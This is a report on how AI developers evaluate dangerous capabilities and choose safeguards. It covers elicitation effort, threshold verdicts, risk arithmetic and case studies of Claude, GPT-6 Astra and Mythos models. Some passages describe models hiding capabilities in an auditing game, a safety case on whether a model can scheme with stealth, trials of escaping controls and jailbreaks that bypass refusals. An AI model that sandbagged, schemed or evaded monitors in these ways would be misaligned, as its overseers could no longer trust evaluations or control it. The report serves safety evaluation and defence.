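Testers who do too little can underestimate a model's capabilities. For example, two researchers improved scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by letting models use tools and reason step by step. If someone discovers a method like that after a release, the developer may find that it released the model with too few safeguards.

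To be cautious, a developer could put more effort into looking for capabilities than any attacker would, in both quality and quantity. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort, but they acknowledge that the right amount is still "an open question".

Matching the attacker is still a useful standard if the developer specifies the attacker. The tests would be very different for a lone novice with a chat subscription, a criminal group with a fine-tuning account and a state that has stolen the weights. Testers usually have better access and more expertise than the novice, but attackers together have more time. For an open-weight model, people may build on each other's methods for years, so the extra effort that Shah and colleagues consider excessive seems easier to justify.

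Company policies do little to settle this question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 39% in this area, the lowest such figure of the four areas examined. The paper also found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

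A workable rule is to stop as soon as the model crosses the threshold, since a higher score won't change the need for safeguards. If it stays below, testers should continue until they have matched the attacker's effort and a new kind of method adds little. They should then check that

best score + allowance for later improvements < threshold

The new method has to differ in kind from the earlier ones because similar methods tend to fail together. In the auditing game, the testers tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, and one of the models hiding its capability improved less than some harmless models did. Testers relying on prompting alone would have had reason to stop looking, but training later brought out that model's hidden capability.

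### A record of the effort

Testers can make the decision to stop open to review by recording each method with its cost and its gain. This invented record is for a test with a threshold of 60:

| Method | Staff hours | Computing cost | Best score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 20 | $500 | 22 | – |
| Better prompts | 40 | $1,000 | 25 | 3 |
| Tools and scaffold | 120 | $8,000 | 34 | 9 |
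| Removing refusals | 60 | $20,000 | 37 | 3 |
| Training on format and tools | 80 | $30,000 | 40 | 3 |
| Training on the domain | 400 | $600,000 | 44 | 4 |
| More domain training, with new data | 150 | $250,000 | 45 | 1 |

The relevant score depends on the form of release. If the developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, it should use 37, because some users will get around the model's refusals. If customers can fine-tune, the score is at least 40, and higher if domain training could pass the developer's checks. For open weights, the score is 45.

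The allowance should be based on past releases. Suppose outside users improved the developer's last two open models by 6 and 10 points in the year after release. Adding the larger figure gives 45 + 10 = 55, which is below the threshold, so the testers can stop. If the larger figure had been 16, the total would have been 61 and the question would still be open, even though the last method added only one point.

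The record should also include the methods that failed, the source and quality of the demonstrations, and any method the testers skipped for lack of time. In the auditing game, the testers skipped the method that would probably have exposed Oak.

An allowance also needs an expiry date. The developer should test again then, or sooner if someone publishes a method that improves a similar model by more than the allowance.

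## Judging whether the threshold has been crossed

Once testing stops, the developer has a best score, a record of the effort behind it and an allowance for what outsiders might still add. It can then reach one of three verdicts:

- *Crossed.* The model has shown the ability that the capability threshold describes.
- *Not crossed.* Even with allowances for chance and for the elicitation gap, the model's performance stays below the threshold.
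- *Cannot be ruled out.* The evidence is too weak for either of the other verdicts.

For a single test with an indicative threshold T, the choice follows from arithmetic. Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval around the best score, and let g be the allowance for the elicitation gap.

- Crossed: L ≥ T
- Not crossed: U + g < T
- Cannot be ruled out: any other result

Suppose the threshold T is 30% and the interval for the model's score runs from 18% to 27%. If the developer adds an allowance of 2 points for better methods, the highest plausible score is 29%, which is below the threshold. If the allowance is 6 points, the highest plausible score is 33%, and the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The allowance applies only to the upper end because better methods can raise a score but can't undo a success that the testers have already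 checked.

The capability threshold itself is a description in words, so someone still has to judge what all the tests together show about it.

### How much a run of failures shows

If a model succeeds at a proportion p of tasks, the chance that it fails n tasks in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest success rate still compatible with a clean run of failures, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

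p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

This gives about 14% for 20 tasks and about 3% for 100. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answers.

The next table adds an invented allowance of 8 percentage points for the elicitation gap.

| Tasks, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8.3% |

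If the threshold were a 5% success rate, adding tasks could not show that this model is below it. A longer test would measure more precisely how the model performs with the testers' tools and prompts, but not how much other tools and prompts would add. The developer would have to improve its elicitation until it could justify a smaller allowance for untested tools and prompts.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the ones an attacker would face. Twenty versions of the same problem may provide little more evidence than one, and five attempts at each of 20 tasks do not count as 100 independent tasks.

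Even a 3% success rate may be too high to dismiss. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts and tell which ones worked would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

### Weighing the two possible mistakes

A developer can add safeguards that the model didn't need, at a cost of C<sub>1</sub>, or miss a crossing, at a cost of C<sub>2</sub>. If p is now the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, treating it as crossed has an expected cost of (1 − p)C<sub>1</sub>. Treating it as below the threshold has an expected cost of pC<sub>2</sub>. Adding the safeguards is therefore cheaper when

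p > C<sub>1</sub> / (C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>)

If wrongly omitting the safeguards is 50 times as bad as adding them unnecessarily, the developer should add them when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1/51, or about 2%. A developer that says it can't rule out a crossing rarely means that the chance is below 2%, so "cannot be ruled out" usually leads to the same safeguards as "crossed".

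All three inputs are guesses. C<sub>1</sub> is the easiest to estimate, since a company can count the legitimate requests it blocks and the sales it loses, but it can't count the security flaws that defenders fail to fix as a result. C<sub>2</sub> is harder to estimate because it measures the harm from a disaster that may have no precedent. If C<sub>2</sub> were 10 instead of 50, the cut-off would be 9%, and if it were 1,000, the cut-off would be 0.1%. C<sub>2</sub> should include only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent half the total harm, C<sub>2</sub> falls from 50 to 25 and the cut-off rises to nearly 4%.

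The probability that a model has crossed the threshold is also a guess. The developer can't read it from a confidence limit on the model's success rate, and needs to estimate how often its tests would miss a dangerous model. Suppose the developer puts the probability at 10% before testing, and the tests find nothing alarming. A model below the threshold would produce that result 95% of the time. If a model above it would do so 10% of the time, the probability falls to 1.2%, under the 2% cut-off. If the tests used weaker elicitation and would miss such a model 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 3.4%, and the developer should still add the safeguards.

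One objection is that a large enough C<sub>2</sub> would make every model count as having crossed the threshold. A model well behind others that have been fully tested can have a low enough probability of crossing to avoid this, but a frontier model probably can't, at least if a missed crossing is a thousand times worse than needless safeguards. A developer that accepts that ratio should apply the safeguards by default and use testing to justify removing them.

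### Claude Opus 4 and the first verdict on Astra

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced that Claude Opus 4 would have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although the company had not determined whether the model needed them. ASL-3 was meant to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers, and all of Anthropic's earlier models had shipped under the baseline, ASL-2. The company's policy at the time required ASL-3 both for models that had reached the threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

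In Anthropic's uplift trial, Opus 4 came just short of the preset limit. Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began building the protections at that point because it expected later models to need them. Applying them early let the company test and refine them before they were essential. The cost rule leaves out this benefit, so it overstates the harm of a false alarm. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if further testing cleared the model. Although it was unsure whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, it ruled out any need for the level above.

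On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, lists the steps the company took based on that conclusion alone. It isolated its testing environments, restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

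On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the verdict to "meets", citing the expert trials on a browser and an operating system and the tests on newly disclosed browser flaws. OpenAI released the model two days later.

OpenAI had already begun preparing safeguards suited to a Critical model before it reached the firmer verdict, so the verdict changed less than its wording suggests. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent another 25 days in development under the older controls. That delay would have mattered because a model that might break into systems on its own poses a danger before any customer has access.

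### Does "Critical" follow from its definition?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. The company's summary of its verdict matches the one that involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The published evidence supports some parts of that definition better than others.

| Part of the definition | Published evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on previously unknown flaws | Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Yes |
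| No human intervention | Experts set the goal and gave no ideas | Yes, with one qualification |
| Hardened targets | An official browser release and a hardened operating system | Yes, in OpenAI's own trials |
| "Many" critical systems | Two named types of target | Unclear |
| All levels of severity | Both attacks were severe, with no breakdown by level | Probably |

Astra's first successful attack on the browser was against a version that lacked some of the public product's protections. Experts, rather than Astra, noticed this and asked it to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra did so in another 12 hours, without technical help.

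The outside tester, Irregular, got a more mixed result. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 (38%) of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

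These findings can both be right. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's own trials allowed web access and long runs with many subagents. The testers may also have defined "fully hardened" differently. Seven failures are weak evidence of inability. By the formula above, they are compatible with a success rate as high as 35%, and they count for less than a verified success in another laboratory.

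That reasoning doesn't settle whether the word "many" applies, which requires a count. OpenAI describes "several" long trials on real targets but gives results for only two. Two successes in two trials would be much stronger evidence than two in ten.

Another internal test provides a little more evidence. It had 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. That is a good number of targets, but each was a single component that would normally sit behind further layers of protection.

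The published case that Astra crossed the threshold by the other route is weaker. That route requires a model to devise new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but the card doesn't show that the targets were hardened or that the strategies were new.

On the public evidence, it is certain that we cannot rule out Astra meeting the threshold. It is reasonable to judge that Astra does meet it, but that depends on how many systems count as "many". The difference had no effect on Astra's safeguards, but it would matter to a regulator who had to enforce the definition. OpenAI could help by stating a number of targets and the protections they must have.

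### Astra in biology and AI research

Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four High-level biology tests after the company corrected for refusals. Interpreting this result depends on what the tests measured, not just on how many the model passed. Failing one test could be enough to clear the model if each test measured a separate step that an attacker had to complete. But if the tests measured the same skill in different ways, one convincing pass could be enough to raise concern.

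OpenAI's four tests are closer to the latter case because they all concern practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, so the model's failure on the published-protocols test gives little reassurance. But two of the three tests it passed may be saturated, and none of the four involved a novice doing laboratory work. The verdict, in this report's terms, is therefore "cannot be ruled out". OpenAI calls its High classification precautionary and says that laboratory trials could still reverse it.

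Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on a test of predicting whether altered versions of a gene-delivery virus would package properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, where 1 is perfect. It did not improve on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, but both are about three-quarters of the way from a simple open model's score of 0.288 to the threshold.

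Other results did improve. When SecureBio asked helpful-only versions of the models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

All four Critical tests measure biological design and prediction. OpenAI also lists creative ideas, laboratory help, operational help and automation as bottlenecks for expert attackers. It is fair to conclude from the four low scores that the model has not crossed the threshold, but this conclusion relies on preliminary thresholds and assumes that an attacker would need the model's help with design. An expert who could already design a pathogen, or who had specialist software for it, might gain more from help with one of the other steps.

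OpenAI also judged that Astra was below High for AI self-improvement. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research that had taken its staff hours or days to fix. OpenAI places this score below its indicative threshold. With only 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so the test alone could support OpenAI's judgment only if the threshold were above 88%. The threshold would have to be higher still to allow for better elicitation.

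### A direct trial with 153 novices

Most of the biology tests are proxies, in which a model answers questions and no novice takes part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

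The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favoured the AI group. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap slightly too small to be statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these comparisons largely repeat each other because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A model fitted to all five tasks after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

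The trial was too small for the completion rates observed. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models, so the trial is a late check on Anthropic's precaution. It doesn't settle the matter, because a twofold improvement, the limit Anthropic had used in its own trial, is well inside both of the ranges above. The verdict for the models of mid-2025 is still "cannot be ruled out", although the most likely effect is modest.

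The proxy tests probably overstate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Models often gave the participants incorrect advice about materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique makes it easier to copy.

The trial may also understate what a determined person could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, could not study the subject outside the sessions, and in 40% of cases never showed a model a picture of their work. But they had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

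Such trials are of limited use in a release decision because their results can come too late. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4's release. Developers can, however, run proxy tests before every launch. It therefore makes sense to add safeguards based on proxy tests and to require evidence from direct trials before removing them, as OpenAI proposes to do for its High classification.

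### Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

Anthropic has become less sure that its models are below CB-2. In June 2026, it called its verdict on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2, the version on general release, is the same underlying model with strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

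*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence for the November verdict. Teams used the model on two demanding scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

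The model saved a great deal of time but didn't supply good judgement. Judgement seems more important here, since CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, so the verdict is reasonable. The assessment is weakest on elicitation, because the teams reported serious operational problems that may have come from the product and its tools rather than from the model. Better software might have raised the feasibility scores.

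Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to say it had. Each model scores a little higher than the last, and he doubts this method would give warning before the models' usefulness jumps because someone has found a way around their remaining weaknesses. Without a score fixed in advance, no single small improvement looks big enough to count as crossing the threshold.

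*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the problem to the use of a single final threshold. As long as any piece of the full capability is missing, the evidence favours "not crossed". The post proposes intermediate levels with triggers set beforehand, so that partial evidence would count towards stronger measures and the developer would have to justify not adopting them. These levels would serve the same purpose for CB-2 as alert thresholds do for a numerical test.

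More automated tests would also help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision depended heavily on evaluations requiring a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Expert teams can judge feasibility in a way automated tests can't, but a developer can't easily assemble enough teams to measure a small difference between two models.

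If a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, Anthropic would need to be about 98% sure of its verdict, and "some uncertainty" sounds less sure than that. But its models already have safeguards for CB-1, so the comparison should include only the burden of the *additional* measures for CB-2 and the harm that only those measures would prevent. If the existing safeguards would stop most of the attackers in question, a missed crossing would do less harm, and the cut-off probability for adding measures would be higher. Anthropic could make its reasoning easier to check by publishing its estimate of the probability that the threshold has been crossed.

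Mowshowitz disputes a different finding in the November assessment, that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Speeding up research work may not speed up progress by the same factor, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the estimate is just under the threshold and its range extends well past it, so a crossing clearly "cannot be ruled out".

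### What an argument from inability must state

"Not crossed" is a claim that a model is unable to do something, and a developer may use it as the basis of a safety case. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation.
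2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case arguing that its AI was unable to scheme, each working about one day a week for three months (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but found that it left out much of what a decision-maker would need.

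| The argument should state | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Which decision it supports | It was unclear whether Google DeepMind used the case to approve deployment or wrote it only as research |
| What harm it covers | The case did not define "severe harm" |
| What the system includes | The case did not specify whether "the model" meant the model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards |
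| Where people will use it | "Internal deployment" could mean one team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| How long it remains valid | The case did not explain what new behaviour would invalidate it |
| How harm could come about | The claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm had no detailed threat analysis behind it |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves before they could go further. They defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

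They then looked for cases of great harm without great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change that got through ordinary checks caused the damage.

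The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Both incidents were accidents, and a model that meant to do harm might still need stealth to get its change approved. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* does undermine the first step of the argument, because it shows that access to an important system can matter more than skill at hiding. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if the stealth tests were flawless.

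OpenAI used similar reasoning to judge Astra below Critical in biology. It assumed that an expert attacker would need the model's help with biological design, then reported that Astra scored below the thresholds on design. A reviewer using the table would ask OpenAI to defend that assumption for each route to a new weapon, specify which specialist tools the verdict allows for, and name the result that would invalidate the verdict. The last request is the most urgent because models change quickly. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks, less time than the six reviewers spent on a single safety case.

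## Working out which safeguards the result requires

Once a developer judges that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or can't rule that out, the developer has to decide which safeguards the model needs and how strong they must be. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways the harm could happen in the planned release. It assigns safeguards to each one, then chooses how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with the residual risk and any limitations of the evidence.

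### Three routes to harm

A dangerous capability can lead to harm through misuse of the product, theft of the weights, or unauthorised actions by the model. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's examples.

| Route | Safeguards | Ways to test them |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through the product | Refusals, classifiers, account bans, identity checks | Attempts to break the safeguards, cash rewards for outsiders who succeed, attempts by banned users to return |
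| Theft of the weights | Encryption, limits on staff access, controls on outgoing data | Simulated break-ins, outside audits |
| Unauthorised action by the model | Training, limited permissions, monitoring | Staged misbehaviour that monitors should catch, trials of whether the model can escape weaker versions of the controls |

A safeguard against one route to misuse may do nothing against another. A classifier runs on the developer's computers, so a thief can run a stolen model without it. Protecting the weights from theft won't stop a customer who has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

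Developers need to understand each route to harm in detail before they can choose a test. For the High level in biology, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is more concerned about steady access than about a single bad answer. In cybersecurity, a user could combine steps that each look permissible into a harmful operation, so OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations.

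The developer also has to decide what it is claiming about its safeguards, because different claims need different evidence. For each way a user could cause severe harm, OpenAI wants support for at least one of three claims: users can't get the model to help, monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or the people with access won't misuse it. A developer that relies on monitoring has to measure how quickly it can detect and stop a harmful user, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

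### What the company standards require

| Company | Standard for safeguards | Detail fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Examples of safeguards and tests for High, but no standard for Critical |
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely | A company plan to keep or improve its existing protections |
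| Google | Residual risk is at an "acceptable level", supported by a safety case for any Critical Capability Level | A review process and a recommended security level for each threshold |

Anthropic's "strong argument" standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise about what Anthropic will do. The policy separately lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the two can differ a good deal. For models that could help create new biological weapons, the policy recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. Anthropic says, perhaps correctly, that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

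OpenAI and Google can also take competitors into account. If another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it assesses residual risk. Taking competitors into account makes sense for estimating how much danger one more model adds, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

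The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never specifies a level of assurance. Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk are by definition enough for any dangerous model, so an outsider can't use the phrase to identify a failure. "Strong argument" and "acceptable level" have the same weakness. The commentary also finds OpenAI's security principles, such as multi-factor authentication, too general to judge. It would be more useful for OpenAI to state which attackers it expects to keep out and which simulated attacks have failed.

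The companies reply that they can't specify the right measures so far ahead. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold, then choose measures based on the threats at that time. The history of one safeguard supports this. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers. Less than a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported attacks that exploited this separation, and Anthropic built a system that judges the request and answer together. A rule requiring the 2025 design would have preserved the weakness.

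Safety engineers have a similar objection to fixed rules. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases grew out of regulation that sets goals and leaves the methods open. They oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, but also warn of "paper safety", in which writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever the company has built.

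The companies' reply is a good argument against fixing the measures in advance, but not against fixing the result they must achieve. A developer could state how much added harm it will tolerate and leave its engineers free to choose the methods. Anthropic comes closest to this for known biological weapons, where it plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders could check that minimum, though the same robustness provides less safety as models become more dangerous and attackers improve.

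### Calculating the required strength

Suppose 200 people a year would try to misuse a model for a particular kind of attack. Without the model, 1% would succeed, and with an unprotected model, 5% would. The model would raise the number of successes from 2 to 10 a year, adding 8. If the developer will tolerate at most 0.4 added successes a year, or one every two and a half years, its safeguards must prevent 95% of the added successes.

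In general, let N be the number of people who try, p<sub>0</sub> their chance of success without the model, p<sub>1</sub> their chance with the unprotected model, and H the number of added successes the developer will tolerate. The share of the uplift that safeguards must remove is

1 − H / [N × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)]

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Required reduction if halved | Required reduction if doubled |
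|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 200 | 90% | 97.5% |
| Success with the unprotected model | 5% | 86.7% | 97.8% |
| Success without the model | 1% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Tolerated added successes | 0.4 | 97.5% | 90% |

An error of a given proportion matters most when it is in the success rate with the unprotected model. Doubling that rate from 5% to 10% more than doubles the uplift, from 4 percentage points to 9. The rate is also hard to measure, as the wide margins of error in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed.

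The estimate of how many people will try could be off by a much larger factor, because few of them reveal their intentions. The safeguards would have to remove 99.5% of the uplift if 2,000 people tried rather than 200, but only half if 20 did. A developer should therefore publish a range for each input and, if the harm would be irreversible, plan for the end of the range that requires the strongest safeguards.

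The tolerated amount must also cover all three routes to harm. If the developer sets aside 0.1 for theft and 0.1 for unauthorised actions of similar severity, only 0.2 remains for misuse through the product. The safeguards against misuse must then remove 97.5% of the uplift.

Blocking 95% of dangerous requests doesn't necessarily remove 95% of the uplift. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, a user who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. One answer might be of little use in a project that needs dozens, but a jailbreak that works on nearly every request would provide them all. Developers therefore need to know how much effort it would take to get past the safeguards often enough to complete a whole project.

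### A safety case based on attackers' time

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued from inability. Shah and colleagues also describe a second kind, which argues that safeguards control a capability the model has. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for an invented AI assistant and attackers who are novices with less than $30,000. It has three main claims:

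1. The assistant can raise the risk above the tolerated level only by helping novices along one specified route.
2. With the safeguards and the company's response policies in place, the risk from that route stays below the level.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

To support the second claim, people hired to attack the safeguards (a red team) try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered in a given time. Red-team members need to be at least as capable as the novices, be paid well for success and own no shares in the company. When they do something that would normally get an account banned, the developer adds the time a real user would need to get a new one.

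The calculation then compares success with and without the safeguards. Let *r* be the number of requests an attacker needs, Q the number per day that the attacker would make to an unprotected model, and E(r) the days spent getting around the safeguards. If p(t) is the chance of success after *t* days, then

p<sub>protected</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>unprotected</sub>(r/Q)

Expected harm is the expected number of attempts multiplied by the damage from each success and by the average chance of success, which depends on how long people are willing to persist. For example, an attacker who needs 60 answers and gets two a day would finish in 30 days with an unprotected model. If the safeguards take 70 days to evade, the attacker would need 100 days to reach the same chance of success. If only one in 20 attackers would persist that long and the others gained nothing from the model, the safeguards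 would remove 95% of the uplift.

A jailbreak that anyone can reuse could reduce E(r) to almost zero overnight. At 8 added successes a year, losing all protection would use up the year's tolerance of 0.4 in about 18 days if the harm followed immediately. Real projects may take months, which gives the developer some time. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the tolerated level three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so their hypothetical developer could take a month to fix the problem or restrict access. The developer also keeps testing after release, because the number of people looking for weaknesses grows.

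This approach suits slow attacks that need many answers, but works poorly if a few requests are enough or if the harm would happen before the developer could respond. The model also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a more capable assistant might encourage more people to try. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say it relies on some false assumptions that a developer can replace with cautious ones.

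Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases in general for concentrating on the moment of release. They point out that aviation engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with tests as one part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues do cover the period after release but take the trained model as given. A fuller case would include earlier choices, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

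### Refusals and false alarms

OpenAI tests a model's refusals separately from its classifiers. To test refusals of jailbreaks, it had other AI models write prompts intended to jailbreak GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes results from SecureBio, which tested Astra with its safeguards on.

| Test | Safeguards beyond the model's own refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
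|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | Off | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology jailbreak prompts refused | Off | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | Off | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | Off | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmful biology requests refused (SecureBio) | On | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed (SecureBio) | On | 99% | 95.3% |

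In cybersecurity, the share of jailbreak prompts that worked fell from 41% on Sol to 8.5% on Astra. The comparison is somewhat biased against Sol, because OpenAI built the test around prompts that could jailbreak its earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise their style.

The 91.5% isn't comparable to the 95% in the invented example, because it measures one layer of protection against unusually difficult prompts, while the 95% is about completed attacks. An attacker can also try again, and OpenAI tests for this separately. In that test, an attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

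The gap between 99.8% on OpenAI's biology test and 82.9% on SecureBio's shows how much the result depends on which requests are tested. Each organisation drew up its own set, and they may disagree about which requests a model should refuse. SecureBio also noted that the answers safeguards let through vary in how dangerous they are. A developer should find out whether any of Astra's answers to the 17.1% of requests it didn't refuse would help with a real bottleneck.

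As protection improved, the model also refused more harmless biology requests. The share it refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2% on OpenAI's own test and from 1% to 4.7% on SecureBio's.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose a company's service handles 100 million exchanges a day and its classifier blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If users make 100 dangerous requests that day and the classifier catches 95, only about one block in 500 is correct. The company would be wrong to ban people after a single block, and would need to look for repeated attempts or other signs of intent.

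When a classifier detects a restricted request, the system can switch to a weaker model instead of refusing. Claude Fable 5 switches to Opus 4.8 when its cybersecurity classifiers detect such a request. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Early figures reported by SecurityWeek showed that at least 95% of sessions never triggered the switch. Switching models is easier on legitimate users than refusing, but its safety depends on both what the weaker model can do and how reliably the classifiers detect dangerous requests.

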